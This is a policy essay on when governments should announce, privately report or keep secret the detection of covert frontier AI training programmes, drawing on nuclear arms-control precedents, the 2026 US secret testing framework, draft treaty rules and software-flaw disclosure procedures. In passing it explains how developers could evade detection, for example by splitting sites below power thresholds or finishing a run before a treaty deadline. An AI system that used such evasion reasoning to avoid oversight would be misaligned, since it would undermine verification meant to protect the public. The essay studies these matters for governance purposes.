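The basic calculation also leaves out imitation. An additional programme that nobody stops would do 1 unit of harm. After disclosure, the government would have only about a 0.1 chance of detecting and stopping it (0.35 × 0.3), so each additional programme would do about 0.9 units of expected harm. In the example with four later programmes, a 13% chance of provoking one more would cancel the net gain of 0.12. Conversely, if disclosure deterred one developer from starting, it would prevent about 0.9 units of expected harm.

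Officials would not know any of these numbers precisely, but they might be able to say whether they expect two later programmes or twenty, and whether the accused has rivals likely to copy it.

### When a programme is close to a decisive capability

A decisive capability gives its owner an advantage that rivals cannot later undo. If a programme is months away from one, stopping it might be worth as much as stopping three ordinary programmes. Disclosure would then gain 0.9 instead of 0.3, and silence would be the better choice only if the government expected more than 20 later programmes. The source would also be much less valuable in future, because detecting later programmes may not help once a rival has such an advantage.

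Panic or retaliation could reverse this result. Suppose the government expects ten later programmes, so the lost detections subtract 0.45 from the value of disclosure, leaving it 0.45 ahead of silence. If disclosure also adds a 10% chance of a crisis as bad as five unstopped programmes, that subtracts another 0.5, and silence becomes slightly better.

Such a crisis could begin if a frightened state bombed the data centre, if the accused developer used its model before anyone could stop it, or if a competitor abandoned its safety tests to catch up. These reactions become more likely as the capability gets closer, so disclosure becomes more dangerous as the need for it becomes more urgent. A state might also attack without making any public accusation, as Israel did when it bombed the Syrian reactor.

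Disclosure might also come too late to double the chance of stopping the programme, so before announcing anything, the government would need to know who could act and how quickly. If only two cloud companies could cut off the developer's computing power, contacting them privately might achieve more than a public announcement.

### The unpublished US framework

In 2026, US officials made broad claims for secrecy about the testing of new AI models. Companies volunteer their models for these tests, so publishing the results would not expose an informant or warn a suspect, as announcing the detection of a covert programme might, although it could reveal dangerous technical details.

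The June executive order behind the voluntary testing framework forbids agencies from turning it into compulsory licensing, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). The agencies completed the framework by 1 August, but the White House decided to show it only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* noted that the order does not require the government to publish the framework, and that the cyber benchmark is classified.

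Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A small website gives details of the refusal in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), based on the government's letter and index of 30 October. The government withheld all 60 pages that it had found:

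- The framework itself, which is seven pages long.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government cited as the record covering its legal authority.
- 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

In its letter, the government warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", said that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists, and claimed privilege for internal advice. In September a White House spokesperson had given a broader defence, saying that even if material was unclassified, "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In that statement, the spokesperson asserted a right to withhold the material but did not explain what harm publishing it would do.

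Critics have several objections to the Trump administration's secret framework for reviewing AI models. On Protect Democracy's page about its lawsuit, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and to whom, without oversight from Congress or the public. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objects that outsiders can't judge the quality of the tests or see who helped shape them. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) adds that secrecy favours large companies that have read the rules, since open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

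A Semafor columnist accepted part of both arguments. He wrote that secret tests do not inspire confidence, and that nobody approves medicines or cars this way. But he added that early access to models could give the government a head start in offensive cyber operations, and that it would want to keep that knowledge private.

The case for secrecy is stronger for some of these documents than for others. A developer could use a published cyber benchmark to tune its model to stay just under the threshold. Thieves would learn from a list of partners which companies hold unreleased models. But the government withheld the draft order only as privileged advice and did not claim that releasing it would endanger security. It also said it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. Readers can't check the framework for dangerous details without seeing it, and Bot Mutiny found no court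 ruling on the government's reasons.

### The halt to public test reports

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests new models and used to publish its assessments. On 5 May the department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would give it models before release. By 11 May the announcement had disappeared from its website, and officials did not immediately explain why (Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*).

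In June the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing assessments while agencies implemented the executive order, according to unnamed sources cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing internally. A White House spokeswoman said that the administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. She did not say what harm the assessments had done. Some officials thought that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing.

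If the halt was meant to last only while agencies set up the new process, it has lasted a long time. They finished the framework by August, when Congress began asking about the missing reports. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the centre, now renamed, was still not publishing. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others thought closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and money.

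Britain's AI Security Institute offers a partial comparison. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI and Anthropic's own reports on new models had listed several weaknesses that the British institute discovered, but none that CAISI discovered. The British institute has several times CAISI's budget. Its example shows that a government tester can let the public learn about some of its results without publishing every detail, but it does not prove that all such findings are safe to release.

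On 3 December the White House said that companies in its voluntary safety accord had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). After that deadline, the public can ask whether a company has kept its promise, but it still can't see the results of the government's own tests. If officials later announced that a hidden model was unusually dangerous, outsiders would have few official results from known models to compare it with.

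## Who should be told if the public is not?

A government that decides against a public announcement can still tell its allies, an international body or the accused government. The United States has used all three routes for nuclear and missile findings, sometimes in the same case. The routes differ in how much help they bring and in who learns enough to work out the source of the intelligence.

### The accused government

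In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, a confidential forum for complaints about their first arms control agreements. These included the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. The delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, and neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

The commission dealt with several disputes in the 1970s. US officials had noticed a Soviet air defence radar operating during missile tests, which could have been a banned attempt to adapt it for missile defence. They raised the matter in early 1975. The Soviet delegation denied breaking the treaty, but the activity soon stopped. Soviet officials complained about large shelters that hid work on American missile silos from their satellites, and the United States later made the shelters smaller. The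 public learned about these disputes in 1978, when the State Department published a summary.

Privacy helped because each side could change its behaviour without admitting guilt. It helped much less with the radar that US satellites spotted near Krasnoyarsk in 1983. Under the ABM Treaty, new early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, because a radar in the interior could also help guide missile defences. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia.

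The United States raised the radar in the commission that autumn. Soviet officials replied that it was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty allowed. In January 1984 President Reagan publicly reported to Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later his administration dropped the "almost certainly". The Soviet Union let visiting members of Congress tour the site in 1987 and stopped construction soon afterwards. In September 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar. The next month its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had openly violated the treaty, and that the leadership had taken years to learn the whole truth.

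Supporters of publicity can point out that the private complaint achieved nothing, while the public charge made the radar an obstacle to every later agreement. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, dismissed the commission as a carpet under which Soviet violations had been swept. Defenders of quiet talks answer that the accusation brought five years of Soviet denials, along with counter-accusations about American radars in Greenland and Britain. They think Moscow gave way because Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power and wanted arms control.

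The case cannot settle the argument, because Reagan went public within months and nobody knows what longer private talks would have achieved. US negotiators also insisted that the Soviet Union deal with the radar before the two countries signed a new treaty on long-range weapons. This pressure would have mattered with or without publicity. Shevardnadze's account suggests another difficulty, which is that a private complaint may reach leaders whose own officials have misled them.

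The United States also risked little by complaining about Krasnoyarsk. The Soviets knew that satellites could see such a large building, and they could not move it. A covert AI developer could move its model within hours of a private warning. Private notice is more promising when the accused government doesn't know about the project, perhaps because a company on its territory is hiding it. That government could then shut the project down without public embarrassment. If the government runs the project itself, private notice mainly gives it a reason to start hiding the evidence. The US–China AI incident channel has no published rules for either situation.

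### Allies

Allies can join in sanctions and give a second opinion on the evidence, as US analysts did on Israel's photographs of the Syrian reactor.

Carnegie and Carson argue that telling only close allies usually achieves too little, because the governments whose support matters are often not the ones an agency trusts with raw intelligence. In their nuclear example, the United States might show its evidence to Britain and Australia but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board.

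This problem may be smaller for AI, because a few countries control the supply of advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. A government that wanted to cut off a covert project's supply of new chips might therefore need to persuade only a few others. Cutting off new chips would not stop a project that already had its chips or rented them. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a real monitoring agreement would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services.

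Telling more people also makes leaks more likely, as with the State Department's cable on distillation and the Soviet spies at the British Embassy in 1949.

### An international body that can keep secrets

Carnegie and Carson say a government faces a "disclosure dilemma" when revealing its evidence would help expose a violation but would also let others adapt in ways that harm that government. They argue that governments in this position mostly keep quiet.

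Scholars have usually valued international organisations for spreading information among their members. Carnegie and Carson argue that this makes the dilemma worse when the information is sensitive, and that the organisation should instead act as a "bank vault". It would work in three stages:

1. A government gives its evidence to a few vetted officials, who store it securely.
2. The organisation's experts compare the evidence with other sources and look for errors.
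3. The organisation publishes its conclusions, along with any new evidence that it has gathered itself, and keeps the original material secret.

The second stage matters because outsiders have reason to doubt a government that publishes only its conclusions. An organisation with a reputation for fairness can vouch for those conclusions if it has seen the secret evidence. If it also has inspectors, it can send them to follow up on that evidence and publish what they find, as the IAEA did at Fordow.

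The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia shows how such protection can lead a government to share intelligence. The United States helped to establish and fund the tribunal in the 1990s but withheld intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities. The tribunal then held more hearings in private and allowed prosecutors to use intelligence as a lead to other evidence. Carnegie and Carson credit these protections with persuading the United States to provide intelligence that helped prosecutors indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

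In a closed session in February 1993, IAEA officials showed the agency's board American satellite images of a site where North Korea appeared to be concealing nuclear waste. The images persuaded the board to demand an inspection, but North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested their theory on the IAEA, using new data on intelligence that governments had given the agency and an analysis of every known case of nuclear proliferation. They predicted that governments would share more intelligence, especially about their rivals, after the agency strengthened its protection of secrets. They found that stronger protection led to more sharing and to fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

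The finding about sharing is easier to accept than the one about facilities. The agency's reforms came around the end of the Cold War, which Carnegie and Carson say made the reforms politically possible. The end of the Cold War could also have made governments readier to share intelligence and some states less interested in nuclear weapons. The IAEA gained wider inspection powers in the 1990s too, which could have deterred violators even if governments had shared no more intelligence. Both measures also have flaws. Researchers can count only the secret disclosures they can trace, and the number of suspected facilities would also fall if states became better at hiding them.

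The obvious objection to the vault is that its contents could leak. Carnegie and Carson interviewed officials and concluded that the organisations they studied rarely leaked sensitive information. One interviewee admitted that members expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems, but Carnegie and Carson reply that the protection still keeps everyone else out. This is less reassuring for AI, because a state able to break in might also be the one running the covert project.

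### Who gains influence, and who can answer the charge?

*The Disclosure Dilemma* concedes that a secretive organisation gives informed states subtle influence and is less open to the public. A government can share intelligence about its rivals and withhold it about its friends. Outsiders may see that it has submitted evidence against one country without knowing what it has withheld about another. The organisation can't easily correct this by collecting its own intelligence, because states fear that it would use such powers against them.

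Secrecy can keep information from member states as well as the public. Hibbs (2012) wrote in *Intel Inside* that specialists had redesigned the IAEA's safeguards over the previous decade without explaining the changes even to member governments.

Keeping evidence secret can make it harder for the accused to respond, as Iran's case shows. From 2005 the agency received documents from the United States and other governments that suggested Iran had worked on a nuclear warhead. The agency showed Iran some of these documents, but the suppliers often would not let the agency hand over copies. Iran called them forgeries and complained that it could not answer accusations based on documents it could not examine. The agency's leaders asked the suppliers to let them share more.

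Iran had a fair complaint about the procedure, but in 2015 the agency concluded, using its own inquiries as well as the documents, that Iran had run a coordinated programme of weapons-related work before the end of 2003. Iran had no equivalent of the security-cleared lawyers that courts in Britain and Canada sometimes appoint to argue an accused person's side when evidence is secret. Those lawyers generally can't discuss the evidence with the accused after seeing it.

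A false document can also damage the organisation that relies on it. In 2012 the Associated Press published a graph, supplied by an unnamed country, that supposedly showed Iranian calculations for a nuclear explosion. Two physicists soon pointed out a large error in it. Hibbs warned after the report that third-party data could compromise the IAEA's credibility, according to LobeLog's *IAEA Reliance on Third-Party Data Could Compromise Political Credibility*. The error did not prove the graph was forged, but outsiders could find it only because the Associated Press had published the graph. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both the agencies that share it and the organisations that receive it, but considers it critical to effective verification.

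### What the AI proposals say

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules for sharing evidence about hidden AI projects. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body would do the checking but rely on member states for intelligence, because giving it a spy service of its own would be unprecedented. The draft specifies who would receive different kinds of information:

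| Information | Who would receive it |
|---|---|
| A training run above the limits that a member discovers | The technical body |
| A member's suspicion about another member | The suspected member, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council |
| A whistleblower's evidence | The coalition or a member state |
| Findings from interviews with researchers and from embedded auditors | The Executive Council, with sensitive details left out where possible |
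| Everything the technical body receives or produces | The United States and China |
| The purpose and targets of an attack on a project | The public |
| Detailed results of tests on permitted models | Members or the public, if the head of the technical body thinks this may reduce the risk of human extinction |

The rule in the fifth row undermines the vault. Under the draft, the technical body "does not filter or withhold information" from the United States or China, so if US intelligence told it about a secret Chinese data centre, it would have to pass the evidence to Beijing. Neither power would be likely to trust an organisation that held secret evidence about it for the other, which is a reason for the rule. But by Carnegie and Carson's reasoning, the rule would lead both to withhold their best evidence from the body.

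Whistleblowers face the same danger. The draft would protect them from retaliation, and the technical body could reveal their identities only when strictly necessary. But the technical body would also have to give China a report about a secret Chinese project, and the report might identify the whistleblower by including details that only a few engineers knew. The same article contains both rules and does not establish which takes priority.

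The suspected state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An H100 chip is rated at 989 trillion operations a second. If a developer had 8,000 of them and got 40% of that speed, a run at the limit would take:

10²⁴ ÷ (8,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 316,000 seconds

The run would take about 3.7 days, so the developer could start after the complaint arrived and finish before the five-day deadline for a reply. A run 100 times larger would take about a year, leaving time to investigate. Scher and colleagues say the deadline may need to be shorter.

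The United States or China could also block an inspection of a site on its own territory. A host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a request from the Executive Council, but the Council could make that request only by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. In his later study, Scher suggests search warrants approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. These might be harder to block, though he notes that no state has yet requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty.

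AI proposals often focus more on the inspected state's secrets than on the accuser's. Baker and colleagues use "confidentiality" mainly to mean protecting models, data and code from theft. Daley wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else they could reveal. He also wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. These protections might make a state more willing to admit inspectors, but they would do little for an agency worried about exposing an informant.

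The proposals say little about when to tell the public. The draft treaty's articles on intelligence and disputes have no rule for announcing a violation. However, a state that used cyber or military force against a project would have to make a public statement at the time, or as soon afterwards as security allowed. The public might therefore get no official word of a covert programme until after a state had attacked it. The early stages of the plan include "limited public disclosures to highlight emerging risks", but the plan does not say whether these would cover violations.

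Baker and colleagues specify that whistleblowing should be non-public, and none of their six layers is a procedure for announcing findings. Scher lists eight ways to deal with covert projects. In one, world leaders publicly declare that taking part is a serious offence, but none includes a rule for telling the public that someone has been caught.

### Legislatures and cleared reviewers

Legislators can check a secret finding without making it public. US law requires the President to keep the intelligence committees in both houses of Congress "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. For the most sensitive covert actions, the President may limit the briefing to eight senior members of Congress. Committee members could ask why a government had stayed silent about a covert AI programme, or whether its private warnings had worked.

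Access is useful only if legislators read the evidence and understand it. Before Congress voted on the Iraq war in October 2002, members could read the classified estimate of Iraq's weapons, including its dissents. Press reports later found that no more than six senators had read more than its five-page summary. An AI finding would be harder to judge without technical staff with security clearances. Originator control can also keep evidence from legislators. Scher and colleagues note that an agency that receives foreign intelligence may need the supplier's permission even to show it to an oversight body.

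Legislators who disagree with a decision to stay silent have few ways to overrule it. In 2018 the House intelligence committee first used a rule that lets it vote to release classified information, when its Republican majority published a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump adviser. The FBI said the memo left out important facts, and the Democrats published a rebuttal three weeks later. In Britain, the Prime Minister must clear reports by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee before publication. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, and the public did not see it until July 2020.

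Reviewers from outside politics may be more widely trusted. Daley proposes that a panel with security clearances, or one that both states trust, should handle the most sensitive tests of monitoring systems. The panel would keep the methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they were. Britain has tried something similar at home. In 2016 David Anderson, a lawyer who reviewed terrorism laws for the government, and three colleagues with clearances studied about 60 secret cases to judge whether British spy agencies needed powers to collect data in bulk. They reported publicly that the agencies had proved their need for three of the four powers but not yet for the fourth, which covered large-scale hacking. The review took about three months, which could be too slow for a covert training run.

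## What would a disclosure policy for AI need to protect, and how would it work?

A government would need to settle most of its disclosure rules before it detected anything, because a covert training run could finish before a three-month review ended. It would have to decide what an announcement must not expose, who weighs the harm of exposure against the benefits of announcing, and how long they have to do so. It could model its handling of technical detail on the Manhattan Project's tests for releasing atomic secrets, and its decision-making on the US procedure for revealing software flaws.

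### What needs protection

Detection methods lose value once developers learn their limits. If officials explain that they noticed a site because it drew more than 10 megawatts, the next developer can build three sites of 4 megawatts each. Legal limits, however, have to be public, because nobody can obey a limit they don't know. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for instance, would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 22 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to detect, so the smallest illegal site is far smaller than the smallest one an agency is likely to find. Officials should keep the detection limit secret, but they can mention satellites or customs records in general terms, since researchers already discuss them openly. Scher accepts that research on verification could guide evaders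 but thinks the benefits are much larger.

Technical knowledge can be an information hazard, a risk of harm from true information becoming known. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, distinguished several kinds, including detailed data such as the genome of a virus, a general idea that fits in one sentence, and attention drawn to something already public. In an AI case, training code would be dangerous data, and the bare fact that an approach works would be a dangerous idea. Officials would draw attention to a published paper if they mentioned that a developer had relied on it. A sensible rule would let officials describe how a model can harm people, but forbid them to say how the developer built it or how few chips it needed.

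Model weights become a target once people know where they are. Anyone who copies them can keep the model permanently, and a rival state might prefer to bomb the building instead. Officials should therefore never say where a developer keeps its weights. They could name a building that commercial satellites already show, as long as they didn't say it held a finished model. If the developer is on the government's own territory, the government should make sure the weights are secure before it announces the detection.

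Whistleblowers may lose their jobs, their freedom or their lives, and others will then keep quiet. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, found that employees and contracted testers at US AI companies had no whistleblower protections, and that many had signed non-disclosure agreements. California has since passed a law that protects some of them, but it can't protect an engineer in a hostile state. As a safeguard, officials could publish a fact only if at least 50 people knew it, or if it might also have come from a source they were willing to lose. They should also show the whistleblower the draft where that is safe, because an insider knows which details only a few colleagues had.

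A disclosure policy would also need to protect the secrets of companies that supply evidence. O'Brien and colleagues found that AI companies feared leaks from government, which could expose their trade secrets and damage their reputations. When an agency receives evidence, it could agree in writing with the company on which parts it may publish. The company could remove its own secrets but could not veto the finding, because it may compete with the accused.

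A firm wrongly accused of covert AI development can lose customers and face sanctions long before anyone clears it. An accusation can also hurt employees whom a developer wrongly blames for leaking the evidence. A policy could require an independent check before officials name a company, give the company a short time to respond, and bar officials from naming individuals unless prosecutors have charged them.

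If officials announce a detection during a live investigation, suspects can wipe servers and move chips. Prosecutors should be able to request a delay, but should have to renew the request every 60 days and give reasons. The US investigated Megaspeed for two years before blacklisting it, and an unlimited delay would have kept the whole matter from the public throughout.

A similar rule should apply when diplomatic channels are open. The foreign ministry could ask to delay the announcement, but only as long as the accused keeps taking verifiable steps, such as admitting inspectors or switching off chips. Without that condition, officials could keep delaying by citing upcoming summits that an announcement might disrupt.

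Almost any of these interests could be used as an excuse to withhold information, so anyone who asks to keep a detail secret should have to give the reason in writing and say when it will expire. Avoiding embarrassment or protecting a favoured company should not count as a valid reason.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

A country that learned nuclear secrets still couldn't build a bomb without uranium or plutonium, which took large plants to produce. AI developers need chips, but much of what they know is easy to copy. Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and therefore hard to secure. The finished model is also easy to copy. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion learned numbers, which would fit on a portable drive at one byte each, and anyone who copied them would have the model itself rather than instructions for building it.

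A data centre of almost any size could also have ordinary customers. The Fordow enrichment plant was too small to fuel a power station, which made an innocent explanation hard to believe. An accusation about a data centre is therefore more likely to be wrong, and sabotage is more likely to hurt people who have nothing to do with the covert work, such as hospital patients whose records are stored in the same building.

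Private companies hold much of the evidence. In 1949 the US Air Force collected debris from the Soviet test with its own planes, but an agency that suspects distillation needs logs from Anthropic or OpenAI. A company can refuse to share its logs, publish them before the government does, or share only the ones that suit it. A disclosure policy would therefore have to cover agreements with companies as well as the conduct of officials.

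### The written tests behind the Smyth Report

On 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released an account of how it had developed the atomic bomb. The physicist Henry Smyth had written it for General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, reproduces the tests that Smyth and Richard Tolman, one of Groves's scientific advisers, used to decide what went in:

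1. The information was important for understanding the project as a whole, or it was of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists already knew it, or could guess it from what they knew and from the fact that the project had succeeded.
3. It had no real bearing on producing bombs, or a group of 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

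According to Quist, a fact had to meet at least one condition in each of the three categories. The original wording is less clear because it joins the second and third categories with "or", which might mean that a fact outsiders could guess would qualify even if it helped directly with making bombs. Smyth and Tolman could settle such doubts between themselves, but a policy for many agencies would need clearer wording.

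The second test took account of what the bomb had already revealed. Quist calls Hiroshima the first declassification of atomic information. Nagasaki was the second, because it showed that plutonium would work in a weapon. A scientist could combine that knowledge with published physics to rule out many dead ends. An announcement that a covert AI project has succeeded would similarly help others rule out dead ends, even if it omitted every technical detail.

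The government had two main reasons to publish anything. In a September 1944 letter quoted by the Department of Energy, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, told the Secretary of War that releasing information would be essential once someone had used the weapon. Smyth later recalled that security officials also wanted a report, because they thought complete secrecy was impossible with so many people involved and that an official account would limit what others could say.

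Soviet officials quickly had the report translated and printed about 30,000 copies. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear programme, considered its details invaluable to any country starting out, because they showed which approaches could succeed. He still thought publishing it was right, since total silence would have encouraged leaks. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission called its publication a serious breach of security. The report's effect on the Soviet bomb project is hard to judge, because Soviet spies had already supplied far more detail than it contained.

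The first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned that fission products had unexpectedly "poisoned" the reactors at Hanford and nearly stopped them from working. Groves had the sentence removed from the next edition, but the Russian translation, which mostly followed that edition, included it anyway. The translators had evidently compared the two editions and could see from the deletion that the sentence mattered. A government that published too much about an AI technique would face the same problem, because quietly editing the web page could draw attention to what was removed.

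The third test from 1945 would work badly for AI because many useful training methods would look harmless under it. Anything a small group could find in a year was considered not worth hiding, which was reasonable when the hardest part of making a bomb was industrial. In AI, small groups can discover things that matter at the frontier. About half of the innovations in Barnett's analysis of two leading models took less than roughly 10²¹ operations each. Eight H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could do that much computation in under four days, or about 100 times in a year.

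A better test for AI would be how much time a detail would save a capable group trying to copy the programme. Officials could publish the detail if outsiders need it to judge the finding or protect themselves, and if it would not noticeably shorten the group's work. Experts would have to estimate the time saved, and they could be wrong.

After the war, Tolman led a committee of scientists that wrote fuller rules. The committee listed eight reasons for releasing information, such as advancing science, and three against: harm to military security, to the American position in international talks, and to patents. It decided that information should not be released simply because nobody could keep it secret. It expected the weight of each reason to change with time. For AI, a detail that would save a rival a year of work in January might be common knowledge by December, so each decision would need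 a review date.

The committee's list of secrets was itself sensitive because it gave an overall picture of the project, so reviewers received only the parts they needed. An AI policy could likewise state its principles publicly and keep the list of protected techniques in a secret annex.

Written rules still required judgement. At first the Army refused to release anything that the guide did not specifically call unclassified. Several scientists objected that it was meant as broad guidance, and the Army soon agreed that expert reviewers could use their discretion. By the end of 1946 the project had declassified about 500 documents.

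### Coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities

Smyth and Tolman decided what to tell the public, but cybersecurity researchers more often ask who should be told first. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it. In 2024 O'Brien and colleagues proposed a similar system for "dual-use" AI capabilities, which can do serious harm as well as good. They based it on interviews with 66 experts from governments, companies, universities and elsewhere.

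The proposal has three roles. Finders discover a capability, and may be the developer, an outside tester or a government laboratory. A coordinator, preferably inside the US government, receives their reports and judges how urgent they are. Defenders then act on the reports. Defenders include agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and, for biological risks, firms that make DNA to order.

A disclosure policy aims to give defenders as much time as possible before others learn of the capability. This works only if attackers either don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. Announcing a covert AI programme reveals that the capability exists. If the weights are easy to steal or the method is easy to copy, attackers may soon have such a model too.

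In their invented cyber example, a company discovers partway through a training run that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, who alerts the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. The company tightens its security while CISA verifies the result and informs the White House. Agencies then use the model to find weaknesses in power and water systems so that operators can repair them. A year later an adversary builds a similar model, but its attacks do little damage.

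That story depends on a cooperative developer. An agency that discovers a covert project can't ask the developer to guard its weights better or lend out its model. It can still warn defenders about the kind of attack to expect, and with luck its own country's AI companies will have a similar model that can find the same weaknesses.

O'Brien and colleagues also explain why people might not report what they find. A tester could break the law by confirming that a model reveals nuclear secrets, and an independent researcher had no obvious office to contact. They warn that researchers without a trusted way to report may publish too early and accidentally alert attackers. A disclosure policy for covert programmes would also need a trusted way to report, since the best informants might otherwise go to a newspaper.

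The government never adopted the full proposal. It was designed around Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report some test results. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress does not appear to have created the coordinator. The testing framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 does part of the same job, but it is voluntary and agencies have kept its terms secret.

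AI companies have tried part of this idea themselves. In 2026 Anthropic started a project called Glasswing, which used its Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in other people's software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, and later opened a public ledger of those it had disclosed. The security company VulnCheck welcomed the ledger but noticed that it omitted the only catalogued flaw Anthropic had mentioned in its first announcement. Outsiders could spot the omission because they had two public records to compare.

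### How the US government decides whether to reveal software flaws

Intelligence agencies also find software flaws, and they may want to use them for spying instead of having them fixed. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) describes how US agencies decide which to do. "Equities" here means each agency's interests in the outcome. The policy favours telling the software's maker about a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

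Ten government bodies sit on the review board: the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office, and the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Treasury, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, runs the secretariat, so it helps administer the process that decides whether it may keep its own tools.

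The board considers four groups of questions:

- Defence: how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the maker would fix it.
- Intelligence and law enforcement: how useful the flaw is, whether agencies have other ways to get the same information, and whether disclosure would reveal sources or methods.
- Business: what could happen to the government's relations with companies if they learned that it had known.
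- Foreign relations: what could happen to its relations with other countries.

An agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to object. If any object, the agencies have another seven business days to agree before the board takes over. The board meets monthly, or sooner if necessary, and votes if it can't agree. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to more senior officials. Once the board decides to disclose a flaw, the maker should be told within seven business days where possible.

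News of a disputed flaw that just missed a monthly meeting could therefore take about eight weeks to reach the product's maker, even without an appeal. That delay may be acceptable for a flaw that nobody else has found. In an AI case, the developer could use that time to finish training.

If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year. These reviews seem to make a difference. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that 39 flaws were disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year, 10 of which came from reconsidering decisions made in earlier years. ODNI did not know how many of the 39 flaws had been fixed.

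The public figures do not include how many flaws the agencies kept. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that, by law, a classified version tells Congress how many flaws agencies submitted for review and how many they excluded from it. Without those numbers, the public can't tell whether the 39 disclosed flaws were most of the total or a small part of it. Even the public appendix attracted little notice when Senator Ron Wyden published it.

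The main criticism concerns the exclusions, which are detailed in a classified annex. Agencies can keep a flaw out of the normal review if an agreement with a partner restricts it or if it belongs to a sensitive operation, so an agency that prefers secrecy can benefit from signing a contract that requires it. A similar problem arose in 2016, before the current policy, when the FBI paid a contractor to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

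*OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (Open Technology Institute, 2017) welcomed the publication of the rules for what it called a "highly secretive process". Publication let outsiders see who votes and on what grounds, and no obvious harm followed. A government could probably publish its rules for announcing covert AI programmes just as safely, while keeping individual decisions secret.

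The software policy's preference for disclosure would be harder to apply to covert AI development. Disclosure works for software because the maker of a flawed program usually wants to fix it, but the people who could remove the danger from a covert AI project are often the ones hiding it.

### A possible policy

The following policy combines ideas from these precedents and from the nuclear, missile and AI cases. No government is known to have adopted it.

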